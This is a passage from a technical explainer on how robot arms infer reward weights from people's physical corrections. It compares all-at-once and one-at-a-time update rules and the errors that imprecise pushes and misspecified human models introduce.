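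For simple features like these, spreading does not make the slip larger relative to the intended change, since the height count grows by the same factor. Spreading does more harm when a feature depends on what is nearby. If a sideways slip early in the task is spread along the path, it can bring the arm's later motion closer to a laptop the person wasn't thinking about.

The formula can also distort a perfect push, because Losey and colleagues apply it to the torques at the joints. For example, an arm might have two equal links, the first reaching out horizontally from the shoulder and the second pointing straight up from the elbow, with the mug at the top. If a person presses straight down on the gripper, the force passes through the elbow and produces no torque there, so the formula bends only the shoulder's path. But when the shoulder turns, the gripper moves outwards as much as it moves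 down, and the mug tips. The intended path therefore includes an outward movement and a tilt, although the push had no outward force or twist.

Losey and O'Malley's original method avoids this problem because it works with the gripper's position and orientation. But it deforms each coordinate separately and cannot determine whether the person meant to change all of them. Ngui and colleagues point out that earlier correction methods all treat the robot's displacement as the person's feedback.

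*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) observes that people's corrections move the joints in coordinated ways. Its method extracts the few patterns that account for most of the movement in a set of human corrections, then limits the robot's own adjustments to those patterns. A similar limit on the intended path would exclude combinations of joint movements that people rarely make, but probably not a habitual slip, because the slip would be one of the patterns.

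Another option is to extrapolate less. Wang and Fitzgerald record the whole movement that follows an intervention and compare it with the robot's plan from that point on, either on average or at 30 matching points. The rest of the path then doesn't have to be guessed, but this method needs more than a brief push.

A deformation also cannot represent a wish for the robot to go slower or faster overall, because it moves each waypoint in space but leaves its time unchanged. Losey and O'Malley assume the overall timing is already right and list this as a limitation. A deformation can change the arm's speed locally, but the task always takes the same time. If a person holds the arm back because it is moving too fast, the robot infers that the mug should be further back at that moment and then catch up.

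A method that can change timing doesn't fully solve the problem. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, tested one with 12 people on a three-jointed version of the OpenWrist. Their robot used each push to adjust a few numbers that described its whole path, including its timing. In one task, only the timing was wrong. The robot did better than one that only deformed its path (p < 0.001), but not significantly better than one that gave way to the person and learned nothing (p = 0.242). Participants found it hard to change the robot's speed. Losey and O'Malley partly blamed the task, which required people to keep speeding the robot up and slowing it down to match a wave's frequency and phase.

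### Deforming the path or learning from it

If the deformed path is what the person wanted, the robot could follow it without changing its weights. Losey and colleagues compared this approach with learning in a simulation where a robot carried coffee over a laptop and a simulated person wanted it to go around. Whenever the robot strayed too far from the preferred path, the person guided it back. Both versions computed the intended path in the same way, but one adopted it as its new plan, while the other used it to update the weight on the laptop feature and then planned again.

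With deformation alone, each correction changed the path only locally, and the person had to keep intervening as these changes built up. The learning robot avoided the laptop after four corrections and then followed the preferred path by itself. Overall, it needed fewer corrections and less effort. (One sentence in the paper has the result for effort the wrong way round, but a figure caption and the paper's conclusion both give it as less.)

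The 2019 experiment found a similar advantage with real people, although the robot learned the shape of its path instead of reward weights. In the two tasks where the path was wrong, it tracked the correct path better than the deforming robot and needed less time in contact with the person. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their confidence that it had learned their path at 6.0, against 2.0 for the deforming robot. They also found it easier to correct (5.1 against 1.4).

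The advantage of learning depends on the robot interpreting the push correctly. If it learns a wrong weight, the error affects later paths too, whereas an error in deforming a path affects only that path. The laptop simulation could not show this problem because the simulated person always guided the robot exactly to the preferred path and only one weight could change.

In another simulation in Losey and O'Malley's 2019 paper, a kitchen robot could adjust its distance from a hot stove but could not represent its distance from the person. The simulated person cared about both. When they pushed the arm away from their body, the robot treated the push as a correction to its distance from the stove. When the missing preference was minor, this robot still did better than one that gave way and learned nothing, but it fell behind as that preference became more important.

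## How does an imprecise push end up as wrong reward weights?

Once the robot has an intended path, the usual learning rule changes every weight in proportion to the difference in feature counts between that path and the robot's plan:

θ′ = θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Here θ is the robot's current estimate of the weights, θ′ is the new estimate, and α is the learning rate, a positive number that sets how strongly the robot reacts. If the intended path runs closer to the table than the plan did, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. If it also runs closer to the person, the weight on closeness to the person goes up, whether or not the person cares about that. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning.

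Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule from the noisily rational model of the person, which allows for some mistakes, but most of that allowance disappears in the derivation.

### From a model of the person to an update

The derivation starts from an observation model, which gives the probability of each intended path if the person's weights are θ. The robot assumes that people intend paths that earn a high reward without straying far from the plan:

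P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / Z(θ)

The constant λ sets the penalty for effort. The normaliser Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every path the person could have intended, so that the probabilities sum to one. The robot can't compute Z(θ) while someone is pushing, because there are infinitely many paths and the total changes with θ.

Laplace's method gets around this by replacing a complicated hump with a bell curve, whose area has a simple formula. Bajcsy and colleagues centre the curve on the robot's own plan, since that is the best path under the weights the robot currently believes. The effort penalty is zero there, so the curve's height is exp(R(ξ_r; θ)). Leaving out a factor for the curve's width, they get

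P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The original formula compared the intended path with every alternative. This one compares it only with the plan.

The robot also needs a prior, a statement of what it believed before anyone pushed. Bajcsy and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on the initial weights θ₀, with P(θ) proportional to exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖²/2α). Treating the pushes as independent pieces of evidence, the robot multiplies their probabilities by the prior and takes the logarithm. It then looks for the θ that maximises

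θ · Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. The effort terms have dropped out because they don't contain θ. The gradient, which is the slope with respect to each weight, is Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − (θ − θ₀)/α. Setting it to zero gives

θ = θ₀ + αΣ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Each new push adds one term to the sum, which is the update at the start of this section.

So α is both the learning rate and the variance of the prior, and a robot that is less sure of its initial weights learns faster. The formula adds up all the corrections without discounting older ones, so a slip in the first second counts as much as the latest push. It also no longer includes the effort penalty, which was the only part of the model that accounted for people letting go early to save themselves work.

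### Better overall, or better in every respect

Other researchers had arrived at the same update from different starting points. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, considered search engines and film recommendations. Someone who clicks on the second and fourth results implies a better ranking than the one shown, though probably not the best one. Their learning rule adds the features of the improved ranking to the weights and subtracts those of the original. Jain and colleagues applied it to robot arms, where a person improves the trajectory by moving a single waypoint.

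Maximum margin planning, an older method, learns from complete demonstrations by searching for weights under which the demonstrated path scores better than every alternative by a clear margin. Its online version gives the same update if the robot treats each intended path as a new demonstration and drops the method's loss function, a condition Losey and colleagues add. The loss function requires a bigger margin over paths that differ more from the demonstration.

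Coactive learning assumes only that the corrected result is better than the one it replaces, and Wang and Fitzgerald assume the same of physical corrections. For a weighted sum of features, this means that θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) is greater than zero. Suppose a push raises the count for closeness to the table by 0.25 and the count for closeness to the person by 0.10. For someone with weights of 0.5 and 0, the push is an improvement because it adds 0.125 to the reward. It is also an improvement for someone with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, who wants the mug kept away from them, because they lose 0.05 on the second feature but still gain 0.075 overall.

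The all-at-once update raises the weight on closeness to the person in both cases. It moves the weights in the direction that separates the two paths' rewards fastest, so it raises the weight on every feature that increased and lowers the weight on every feature that decreased. Even if the robot is right to assume that the push improved the path overall, half of what it concludes from that assumption can be wrong.

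### When does the learning stop?

With the full normaliser, learning from a single push would stop on its own. The slope would be the feature counts of the intended path minus the average counts of the paths a person with weights θ would be likely to intend. As the robot raised a weight, this average would move towards the intended path's counts. Once the two matched, the weights would explain the push and the slope would be zero, so the robot would stop changing the weights.

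Laplace's method replaces that moving average with Φ(ξ_r), which does not depend on θ. Apart from the prior, the expression the robot maximises is therefore linear in each weight and has no peak. This hardly matters for one small step, because the paths a person would probably intend cluster around the plan. It becomes a problem because the robot takes another step at every instant of contact.

Replanning doesn't help much either. The robot builds the intended path by bending its *current* plan in proportion to the force. If the plan is already exactly what the person wants and they are still pressing, the intended path lies a little beyond it, and the weight goes up again. Learning stops when the person stops pushing. (A robot that used the position of the hand would behave differently, since the gap between plan and hand would close as the plan caught up.)

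In an invented example with one feature, the true weight on closeness to the table is 0.5, the robot starts at 0, and each time step of pushing adds 0.05. A person who lets go after ten steps leaves the weight at 0.50. Letting go after twelve steps leaves it at 0.60, and after seven, at 0.35. If a time step lasts a tenth of a second, the two extra steps take 0.2 seconds, roughly the time people need to react to something they see. Pressing 20% harder for ten steps also gives 0.60.

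The robot thus treats a stronger or longer push as a stronger preference. At a weight of 0.60, it favors keeping the mug low over other goals, such as a short path, more than the person would want. The person may then push the other way and overshoot again. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that swings between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it because the person keeps correcting too hard, so the arm never settles on what the person wants.

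### Learning the wrong thing and undoing it

With two features, even perfectly timed pushes can still produce wrong weights. In an invented example, a person wants the mug close to the table (true weight 0.5) and doesn't mind how close it comes to them (true weight 0). Both weights start at 0, and α is 1. Whenever the person presses down, their arm also pulls the mug toward them, so each push raises the table count by 0.25 and the person count by 0.10.

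| What the person does | Weight on closeness to the table | Weight on closeness to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| Presses down | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Presses down again | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pushes the mug away from their body | 0.42 | 0 |
| Presses down lightly | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| Pushes away very lightly | 0.487 | 0 |

After two pushes the table weight is exactly right, but the robot has also learned to bring hot coffee towards the person. To fix this, the person has to give an undoing correction, a push that only reverses an earlier mistake. This push is also imprecise. Taking 0.20 off the weight for the unwanted preference changes the table weight by 40% of that, or 0.08, because the mug rises as it moves away. So the person presses down again, which brings back a little of the unwanted preference.

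The errors shrink, since each correction is only 40% as large as the one before. The corrections total 0.83 instead of the 0.50 needed with clean pushes, so the person does two-thirds more work. With a spill of 80% they would do five times as much work as with clean pushes, and with a spill of 100% they would never finish. These figures are optimistic because they assume the person can tell exactly how wrong each weight is, when a real person sees only an arm drifting towards them and has to guess why.

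Mehta and colleagues give a condition for when a push helps at all. If g is the difference in feature counts and θ* is the true set of weights, the update brings the robot closer to the truth only when

2(θ* − θ) · g > α‖g‖²

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0725 for every full push. The left-hand side is 0.25 for the first push and 0.105 for the second, so both help. For an identical third push, the left-hand side would be −0.04, and the robot's distance from the true weights would increase from 0.20 to 0.39. This happens because the intended part of the push now has less error to correct, while the unintended part does more harm than before. A lower learning rate makes the condition easier to meet, but the robot then needs more pushes.

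Losey and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated a person with these true weights. When the person corrected perfectly, the robot learned the table weight and left the other at zero. They then made the corrections random and added the pull towards the body mentioned earlier. Early in the task, the robot learned that closeness to the person mattered, and the person spent much of the second half struggling to undo this. The simulated person intervened in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when the robot changed only one weight per step.

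### Why few corrections make it worse

The difference between habitual and random errors carries over to the weights. If each push adds a bias of b to a feature count, plus a random error of typical size σ, then after n pushes the bias has moved the weight by αnb and the random errors have moved it by only about ασ√n. With α = 1, b = 0.05 and σ = 0.10 (invented again), the two compare as follows:

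| Number of pushes | Error from bias | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Random error is larger than bias at first, equal to it after four pushes, and smaller after that. Both keep growing because the robot adds the pushes up instead of averaging them. The important measure is their size relative to the total change the person meant to make. If the person meant a change of 0.25 per push, random error is 40% of the intended total after one push, 20% after four and 10% after sixteen, while bias stays at 20%.

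Someone correcting a robot in their kitchen will probably push only once or twice, and after so few pushes the random error is still large compared with the intended correction. Their later pushes may also never affect the wrongly changed feature again, in which case the error stays in the running total.

A designer can average over more pushes by lowering the learning rate. At α = 0.25, the person needs eight pushes instead of two to bring the table weight to 0.5. The typical random error in the other weight falls from 0.14 to 0.07, but the bias still contributes 0.10. Requiring four times as many pushes also works against the purpose of learning from pushes.

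Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a general version of this trade-off. They measure regret, meaning how far the system's results fall short of the best possible ones by the user's own standards. Suppose each correction achieves at least a fraction κ of the possible improvement, except for a shortfall that averages s over T rounds. Then

average regret ≤ s/κ + 2C‖θ*‖/(κ√T)

where C is a limit on the size of the feature counts. The part with √T shrinks as corrections accumulate, but slowly: halving it takes four times as many. They also show that no learning rule can improve on this rate in general. The part with s does not shrink for as long as the corrections keep falling short. Feedback needs to be good enough only on average, a result that Jain and colleagues carried over to robot arms.

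But the bound applies to the quality of the results, which can be good even when the robot's weights are false. In the two-feature example, pulling the mug in doesn't make the result worse by the person's own standards, so it doesn't count as a shortfall. The result gets worse only when the robot gives up height or a short path to satisfy the false weight.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about demonstrations. If a demonstrator acts in every situation as though a slightly wrong reward were the right one, part of the robot's loss shrinks with more data, but another part, proportional to the demonstrator's own loss, remains however many demonstrations the robot sees. A person who pulls the mug in on every push looks much like this demonstrator to the robot.

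### When the task ties features together

Even a person with perfect control can give an entangled correction, because sometimes no available path changes only one feature. If the only low route to the table runs past the person's chair, lowering the mug also brings it closer to them, however carefully they push.

Suppose that on every path the arm can take, each unit of closeness to the table brings 0.4 units of closeness to the person. The reward then depends on the two weights only through the combination

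θ_table + 0.4 × θ_person

Weights of (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.5) and (0, 1.25) all give 0.5, so they rank every path in the same order. A robot using the all-at-once update from (0, 0) would end up at about (0.43, 0.17), which also gives 0.5. Its motion would be exactly right, so the person would stop pushing and see no error to undo. The error would show only when somebody moved the chair, because the robot would then carry the mug a bit too high and lean towards the person for no apparent reason.

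Villin and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. In any given environment, the reward can change in some directions without changing the best behaviour, and no amount of data from that environment reveals anything about those directions. The remedy is to observe the person in a different environment. They cite earlier proofs that as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough, and their own method chooses the environments in which a demonstration would be most informative. A household robot can rarely change its surroundings before a person pushes it, but it could at least record that it has only ever seen the two features change together.

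Ngui and colleagues tested a case of this kind, in which a robot had to learn to avoid a laptop standing next to a cup that didn't matter. When the example movements took the arm from high-cost places to low-cost ones, all of their models marked the area around both objects as high-cost, because the movements didn't show which object mattered. When the researchers instead kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right feature. The ambiguity is the same as with reward weights, although this test involved learning a new feature and the researchers produced all the movements themselves.

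The error gets worse if the robot wrongly assumes that the person could have made a more precise correction. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this kind of mistake with a shopper who buys the flashier of two packages without a real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's action has the lowest true reward of all the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

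The all-at-once update compares only the plan and the intended path, because Laplace's method removed the other options from the comparison. The update is therefore the same whether the person pushed clumsily when a clean push was possible or pushed carefully when a clean push was impossible.

### How much does a wrong model of the person matter?

All these errors come from a mismatch between how people push and the robot's model of how they push, and this mismatch does more damage than the clumsiness itself. If the model in the two-feature example accounted for the 40% of every downward push that goes into closeness to the person, the robot could subtract that effect and learn (0.5, 0) from two pushes.

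*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same in simulations. It compared a robot that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption hurt the robot's inferences far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see the better one further away. The robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

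No robot will have a perfect model of the person, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can lead to either slightly wrong or badly wrong weights. For any problem with continuous actions and any set of recorded behaviour, they can construct a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half its largest possible value. Their construction makes the person deviate from the model at precisely the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

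The more hopeful result from Hong and colleagues requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the person. The researchers checked this with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people steering a lunar lander in a video game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that modeled them as near-perfect pilots inferred the wrong landing target. The error fell steadily as the researchers made the robot's model match the players more closely.

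Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less hopeful in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between weights, because numerically close weights can still rank behaviour in opposite orders. For example, someone who very slightly prefers the mug low and someone who very slightly prefers it high have nearly equal weights and push in nearly the same way. Skalse and Abate compare rankings instead. By that measure, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the noisily rational one, even a slight departure from the model can produce the largest possible error. A wrong β, however, causes no error by their measure.

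The measure is better because the ranking determines what the robot does. But their proof of the most negative result allows the true reward to be almost any function, while an arm with three known features can be wrong in far fewer ways. They say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results.

The optimistic guarantee doesn't cover the all-at-once update either, because the guarantee assumes strong log-concavity. This requires the logarithm of the model's probability to curve downwards as the weights change, but Laplace's method makes that logarithm a straight line.

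This rule is linear, so the unintended parts of the pushes shift the weights by exactly α times their sum. A small slip therefore causes a small error in the weights. The planner can still produce a very different motion from that small error when two different paths have nearly equal rewards, as with the high, level path and the low, tilted one described earlier.

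## How does a robot pick the one feature a push was meant to change?

If the accidental parts of a push are usually the smaller ones, a robot could ignore them when learning. This is the idea behind the one-at-a-time update, which Bajcsy and colleagues introduced in 2018. Losey and colleagues give the full derivation.

The method assumes that the person means to change only one feature at each time step of contact. The robot estimates which one and updates only that feature's weight. The person can therefore lower the mug first and level it a second later, and the robot can learn both.

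### Scoring each feature

Let ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), the list of changes in feature counts between the robot's plan and the intended path. To judge which weight the person had in mind, the robot needs to know what ΔΦ would look like if they had corrected that weight perfectly. Losey and colleagues get this from the planner. The current plan is the best path under the current weights, so a slightly different weight would produce a slightly different plan, with different feature counts:

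J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r)/∂θ_i

J_i has one entry per feature. If the robot raises the table weight by 0.1 and replans, and the table count rises by 0.10 and the person count by 0.05, then J_table is (1, 0.5). A perfect corrector who wanted to change only the table weight would move the arm towards that new plan, so ΔΦ would point in the direction of J_table.

Real pushes match this direction only roughly, so the robot treats a better match as more probable:

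P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

The robot picks the feature i* with the largest |J_i · ΔΦ|. It uses the absolute value because the person may want the weight either raised or lowered. The score depends on size as well as direction, so a weight with a strong influence on the path can score higher than one with a weak influence whose direction matches ΔΦ slightly better.

### The shortcut

The obvious way to calculate J_i is to change each weight slightly in turn and replan to see how the best path changes. This takes one extra planning run per feature at every time step of contact, which Losey and colleagues considered too difficult in real time. They instead treat J_i as a unit axis, (1, 0) for the table and (0, 1) for the person. This assumes that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature.

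With this assumption, J_i · ΔΦ is just the i-th entry of ΔΦ. The feature whose count changed most wins, and the robot updates its weight alone:

θ′_i* = θ_i* + αΔΦ_i*

This rule keeps only the largest entry of the all-at-once update and sets the rest to zero. The README of *beta adaptive pHRI*, later software for teaching a Kinova arm by pushing it, lists the two rules as "all" and "max".

In the earlier example, the true weights on closeness to the table and to the person are (0.5, 0), and each push changes the two counts by (0.25, 0.10). The robot picks the table feature both times, so after two pushes its weights are (0.50, 0), which match the true weights. The all-at-once update gave (0.50, 0.20).

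The rule removes a habitual slip completely only if the slip is the smaller change every time. Suppose the pull towards the body varies from push to push in a bell curve around 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the table change stays at 0.25. About one push in 15 will have a pull above 0.25, and on that push the person weight changes by the full size of the pull. Averaged over many pushes, the person weight drifts by about 0.02 per push, compared with 0.10 under the all-at-once update. But this smaller error comes in rare, large jumps, so someone who pushes only twice will either avoid it completely or get a full jump.

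The robot also treats the more likely feature as certain, even when the margin is narrow. If both features were equally likely targets before the push (0.25, 0.10), the probability model, taken literally, gives odds of only about 54 to 46 in favor of the table. The update still assigns the entire correction to the table.

### When the largest change is not the intended one

Suppose the person wants to change only the mug's height above the table, but presses down lightly and accidentally pulls slightly harder than they press, so the push is (0.10, 0.12). The robot leaves the table weight at 0 and raises the person weight to 0.12, so the mug stays as high as before and comes closer to the person.

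Here the all-at-once update does better. It moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.12), which reduces their distance to the true weights from 0.50 to 0.42. The one-at-a-time update increases that distance to 0.51. When the robot picks the wrong feature, it learns from the accidental change and ignores the intended one.

The robot can also fail when the push is exactly what the person intended. If the person wants the mug both lower and closer, and pushes (0.25, 0.20), the robot learns only about the table and ignores the rest of the correction. Mehta and colleagues note that changing one weight at a time slows learning overall. Pushing for longer may not help, because the robot builds each intended path from the current force, and it is likely to keep choosing the table as long as the force keeps the same direction. The table weight then overshoots while the person weight stays the same.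 In practice, the arm should give way downwards as the planned path gets lower, so the person may end up pushing mostly in the direction that still resists. Otherwise, they have to make a separate push to bring the mug closer.

Which feature the robot picks also depends on the units. If the designer measures closeness to the person on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the same push becomes (0.25, 0.40), and the robot changes the person weight instead of the table weight. A change of units also affects the all-at-once update, but there it makes one weight move more or less, rather than switching the robot from one feature to another.

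Losey and colleagues therefore normalize the features and specify that all have the same sensitivity. Giving every feature the same range isn't enough. Suppose height runs from 0 to 1 over half a metre and tilt runs from 0 to 1 over 180 degrees. Lowering the mug by 5 cm changes its height by 0.10, while an accidental roll of 20 degrees changes its tilt by 0.11, so the robot wrongly picks tilt. To avoid this, the designer has to decide how many degrees of tilt should count as much as a centimetre of height, which depends on how people's hands move.

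### What the shortcut leaves out

The unit axes don't account for side effects. Suppose, as above, that the lower routes to the table run nearer the person's chair, so J_table is (1, 0.5), while J_person is (0, 1). For the light push (0.10, 0.12), the table now scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.16 and the person scores 0.12. The full rule correctly picks the table, because lowering the mug would have caused some of the extra closeness to the person anyway.

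These numbers flatter the full rule, though. If the planner really finds the best path for a weighted sum of features, side effects have to match. Raising the table weight slightly changes the person count by exactly as much as raising the person weight by the same amount changes the table count. (The highest achievable reward, as a function of the weights, has the feature counts as its slopes. The entries of J are its second derivatives, which are the same in either order.) So J_table = (1, 0.5) requires the first entry of J_person to be 0.5 as well, unless the planner is only approximate. The outcome for the same push then depends on how strongly the person weight affects its own feature:

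| J_table | J_person | Table's score | Person's score | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the shortcut | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.12 | Person |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 1), approximate planner only | 0.16 | 0.12 | Table |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.16 | 0.17 | Person |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.11 | Table |

When both weights affect their own features equally, the full rule and the shortcut pick the same feature for any push that raises both counts. The full rule corrects the shortcut's choice for the light push only when the plan responds more strongly to the table weight than to the person weight. So the shortcut is probably less harmful than it first appears, at least with two features.

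The full rule still requires normalizing. Doubling the scale of the person feature doubles its recorded change. It also quadruples that feature's own entry in J_person, because each unit of weight now acts on a feature twice as large and the result is measured on the doubled scale. If J_person starts at (0, 1), the person feature's score for the light push would rise eightfold, from 0.12 to 0.96.

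The derivation also leaves a problem unresolved. After picking a feature, Losey and colleagues assume the intended change in feature counts lies along J_i*. With J_table = (1, 0.5), the part of the push (0.10, 0.12) along this direction is (0.128, 0.064). The ordinary update would then raise the person weight by 0.064, although the robot has just concluded that the person meant only the table. The problem doesn't appear with the unit axis, which has only one nonzero entry. A robot using the full J_i would have to raise only the table weight, by 0.128, and accept the extra closeness as a consequence of the new plan.

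Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, still account for a push's side effects but no longer assume that it was meant to change only one feature. They use a Kalman filter, a standard way of updating an estimate and its uncertainty from noisy measurements. The method puts all the J_i side by side in one matrix, H, and replaces the learning rate α with a matrix calculated from H, the current uncertainty and the expected noise. The robot then looks for the combination of weight changes that best explains the push.

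If the feature counts are treated as exact, with J_table = (1, 0.5) and J_person = (0.5, 1), the push (0.10, 0.12) would raise the table weight by about 0.05 and the person weight by about 0.09. The filter subtracts the closeness that lowering the mug would have caused, but still counts the rest as intended. From the side effects of each weight, the robot can learn which features the task links, but not that someone's wrist rolled during the push.

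The filter also records how uncertain the robot is about what it has learned. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes a coffee-carrying robot away from a laptop, and because a table is nearby, the robot learns to avoid both. A robot that tracks its uncertainty can be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table. The one-at-a-time update would change one weight and keep no record of uncertainty about the other.

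### Do people correct one feature at a time?

There is little direct evidence that people focus on specific aspects of a robot's behaviour when they correct it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *QuickLAP* that people typically do, but they cite only the 2018 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues, whose method assumes this. The students in Akgun and colleagues' study who forgot about obstacles until the robot hit one fit the idea, but they were editing poses, not pushing a moving arm.

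A person can also intend a single change that involves several features. Abi Nader and colleagues asked 15 people to correct a simulated car by steering and speaking at the same time. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any of the car's features, such as its distance from traffic cones or its offset from the lane.

People might also correct one feature at a time because they know the robot learns that way. The 2018 abstract describes the method as letting the "human-robot team" focus on one feature at a time, which makes it sound partly like an agreement. In the experiment Losey and colleagues report, the researchers told participants which learning rule the robot was using and how it interpreted corrections, but did not tell them to teach one aspect at a time. A visitor who corrects a robot arm in somebody's kitchen won't have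 been told how it learns.

But the rule doesn't need the assumption to be true. For any one weight, the condition that Mehta and colleagues give comes down to this: the update helps only if the weight still needs more than half the change that the push would make. This holds whatever the person was thinking. The one-at-a-time update is therefore a good restraint when most weights are already about right and a poor one when several are badly wrong, because then even an accidental change in the right direction would have been useful. (For several weights that are wrong at once, the comparison over a whole task is less clear, since wrong updates made early on can cost many later pushes.)

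If people sometimes mean to change several features, the robot could let them say which ones. In QuickLAP, a language model reads what the person says along with the push and labels each feature as relevant or not. The robot then updates the relevant features and barely changes the others. "Stay away from the cones" might make one feature relevant, and a vaguer "Stay away!" might make two relevant.

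Abi Nader and colleagues tested this marking step separately in simulation, using the squared error in the weights after scaling out their overall size:

| Simulated task | Push alone | Push, marked features only | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Car avoiding a cone beside a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |

Marking the relevant features halved the error in the driving task but made almost no difference for the arm. Most of the arm's improvement came when the full method added the language model's estimate of how far each weight should move. So a robot can identify fairly well which features the person meant and still get the size of the change wrong, a problem the one-at-a-time update does not address. Abi Nader and colleagues did not test the rule of picking the largest change, so we don't know how well it would have done.

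### Many features, and features that overlap

The robots in Losey and colleagues' experiments had two or three features each, all easy for people to understand. They acknowledge that real objectives will have more, including some that mean little to the person pushing. More features give accidents more chances to win. Suppose the person changes the intended feature by a fixed amount, while every other feature changes by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The chance that the robot picks a wrong feature is then:

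| Number of other features | Intended change of 0.25 | Intended change of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 13% |
| 10 | 12% | 76% |
| 30 | 31% | 99% |

With ten extra features, the robot still picks the right feature fairly reliably after a firm push, but not after a gentle one. Updating all the features at once also works less well, because every push adds ten small errors that together typically amount to about 0.32, more than the intended change of 0.25. For firm pushes, picking one feature still looks like the better method.

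Real features are rarely independent, and how the designer divides them up can determine which one the robot picks. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from a shelf of breakable things, and the robot has separate features for its distance from a vase, a glass and a laptop. The push changes each of these features by 0.08 but accidentally changes the mug's tilt by 0.12, so the robot picks tilt. If the designer had added the three distances into a single feature for distance from breakable things, it would have changed by 0.24, and the robot would have picked it instead.

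Features can also be linked, so that correcting one disturbs another. Suppose lowering the mug always tips it and levelling it always lifts it again, so the person has to alternate between the two corrections. A robot that interprets each push separately can wrongly infer that the person keeps changing their mind. The method in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead learns from a sequence of corrections and accounts for the connections between them.

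The feature the person cares about may not be on the robot's list. The one-at-a-time update still selects a feature, because it always chooses the one that changes most and has no option to choose none. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related failure in robots that learn their features from people. If a learned feature doesn't carry over to a new arrangement of objects, the robot attributes the correction to a wrong feature, which holds back its learning.

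## Does updating one feature at a time help with real people?

Losey and colleagues compared the one-at-a-time rule with the all-at-once rule, first with a simulated person and then with twelve real people. The simulated person needed fewer corrections to teach the one-at-a-time robot. With real people, the researchers found no difference in effort, and whether the robot learned a better objective depended on how many weights were wrong at the start.

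### A simulated person who pulls the cup closer

The simulated person has the preferences from the earlier two-feature example, a weight of 0.5 on closeness to the table and 0 on closeness to the person. The robot starts with both weights at 0, so only its weight on closeness to the table is wrong. A third weight, on path length, is fixed. The robot is a point moving across a plane, and the person corrects it whenever it strays too far from their preferred path.

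When the person corrects perfectly, the robot behaves identically whether it updates all features at once or one at a time. Its behaviour differs when the person's pushes are noisy, scattered in a bell curve shifted towards their body. Over 100 runs with noisy pushes, the person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with all-at-once updates and 3.56 with one-at-a-time updates, about a third fewer.

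However, the researchers built the bias into the simulation. They had the simulated person pull the cup along a feature whose weight was already correct, which is the kind of error the rule was designed to filter out. They don't say how strong the pull was. If it had usually changed the feature counts more than the intended part of the push did, the one-at-a-time robot would have learned from the pull and ignored the rest. So the simulation shows that the rule works on people who make this mistake, but not how many people make it.

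### The study with twelve people

To test one-at-a-time updates with real people, Losey and colleagues recruited twelve participants aged 18 to 30 from the Berkeley community. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The robot was the same seven-jointed JACO2 arm used in the earlier comparison with impedance control, and its objective again had three features: path length, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's tilt.

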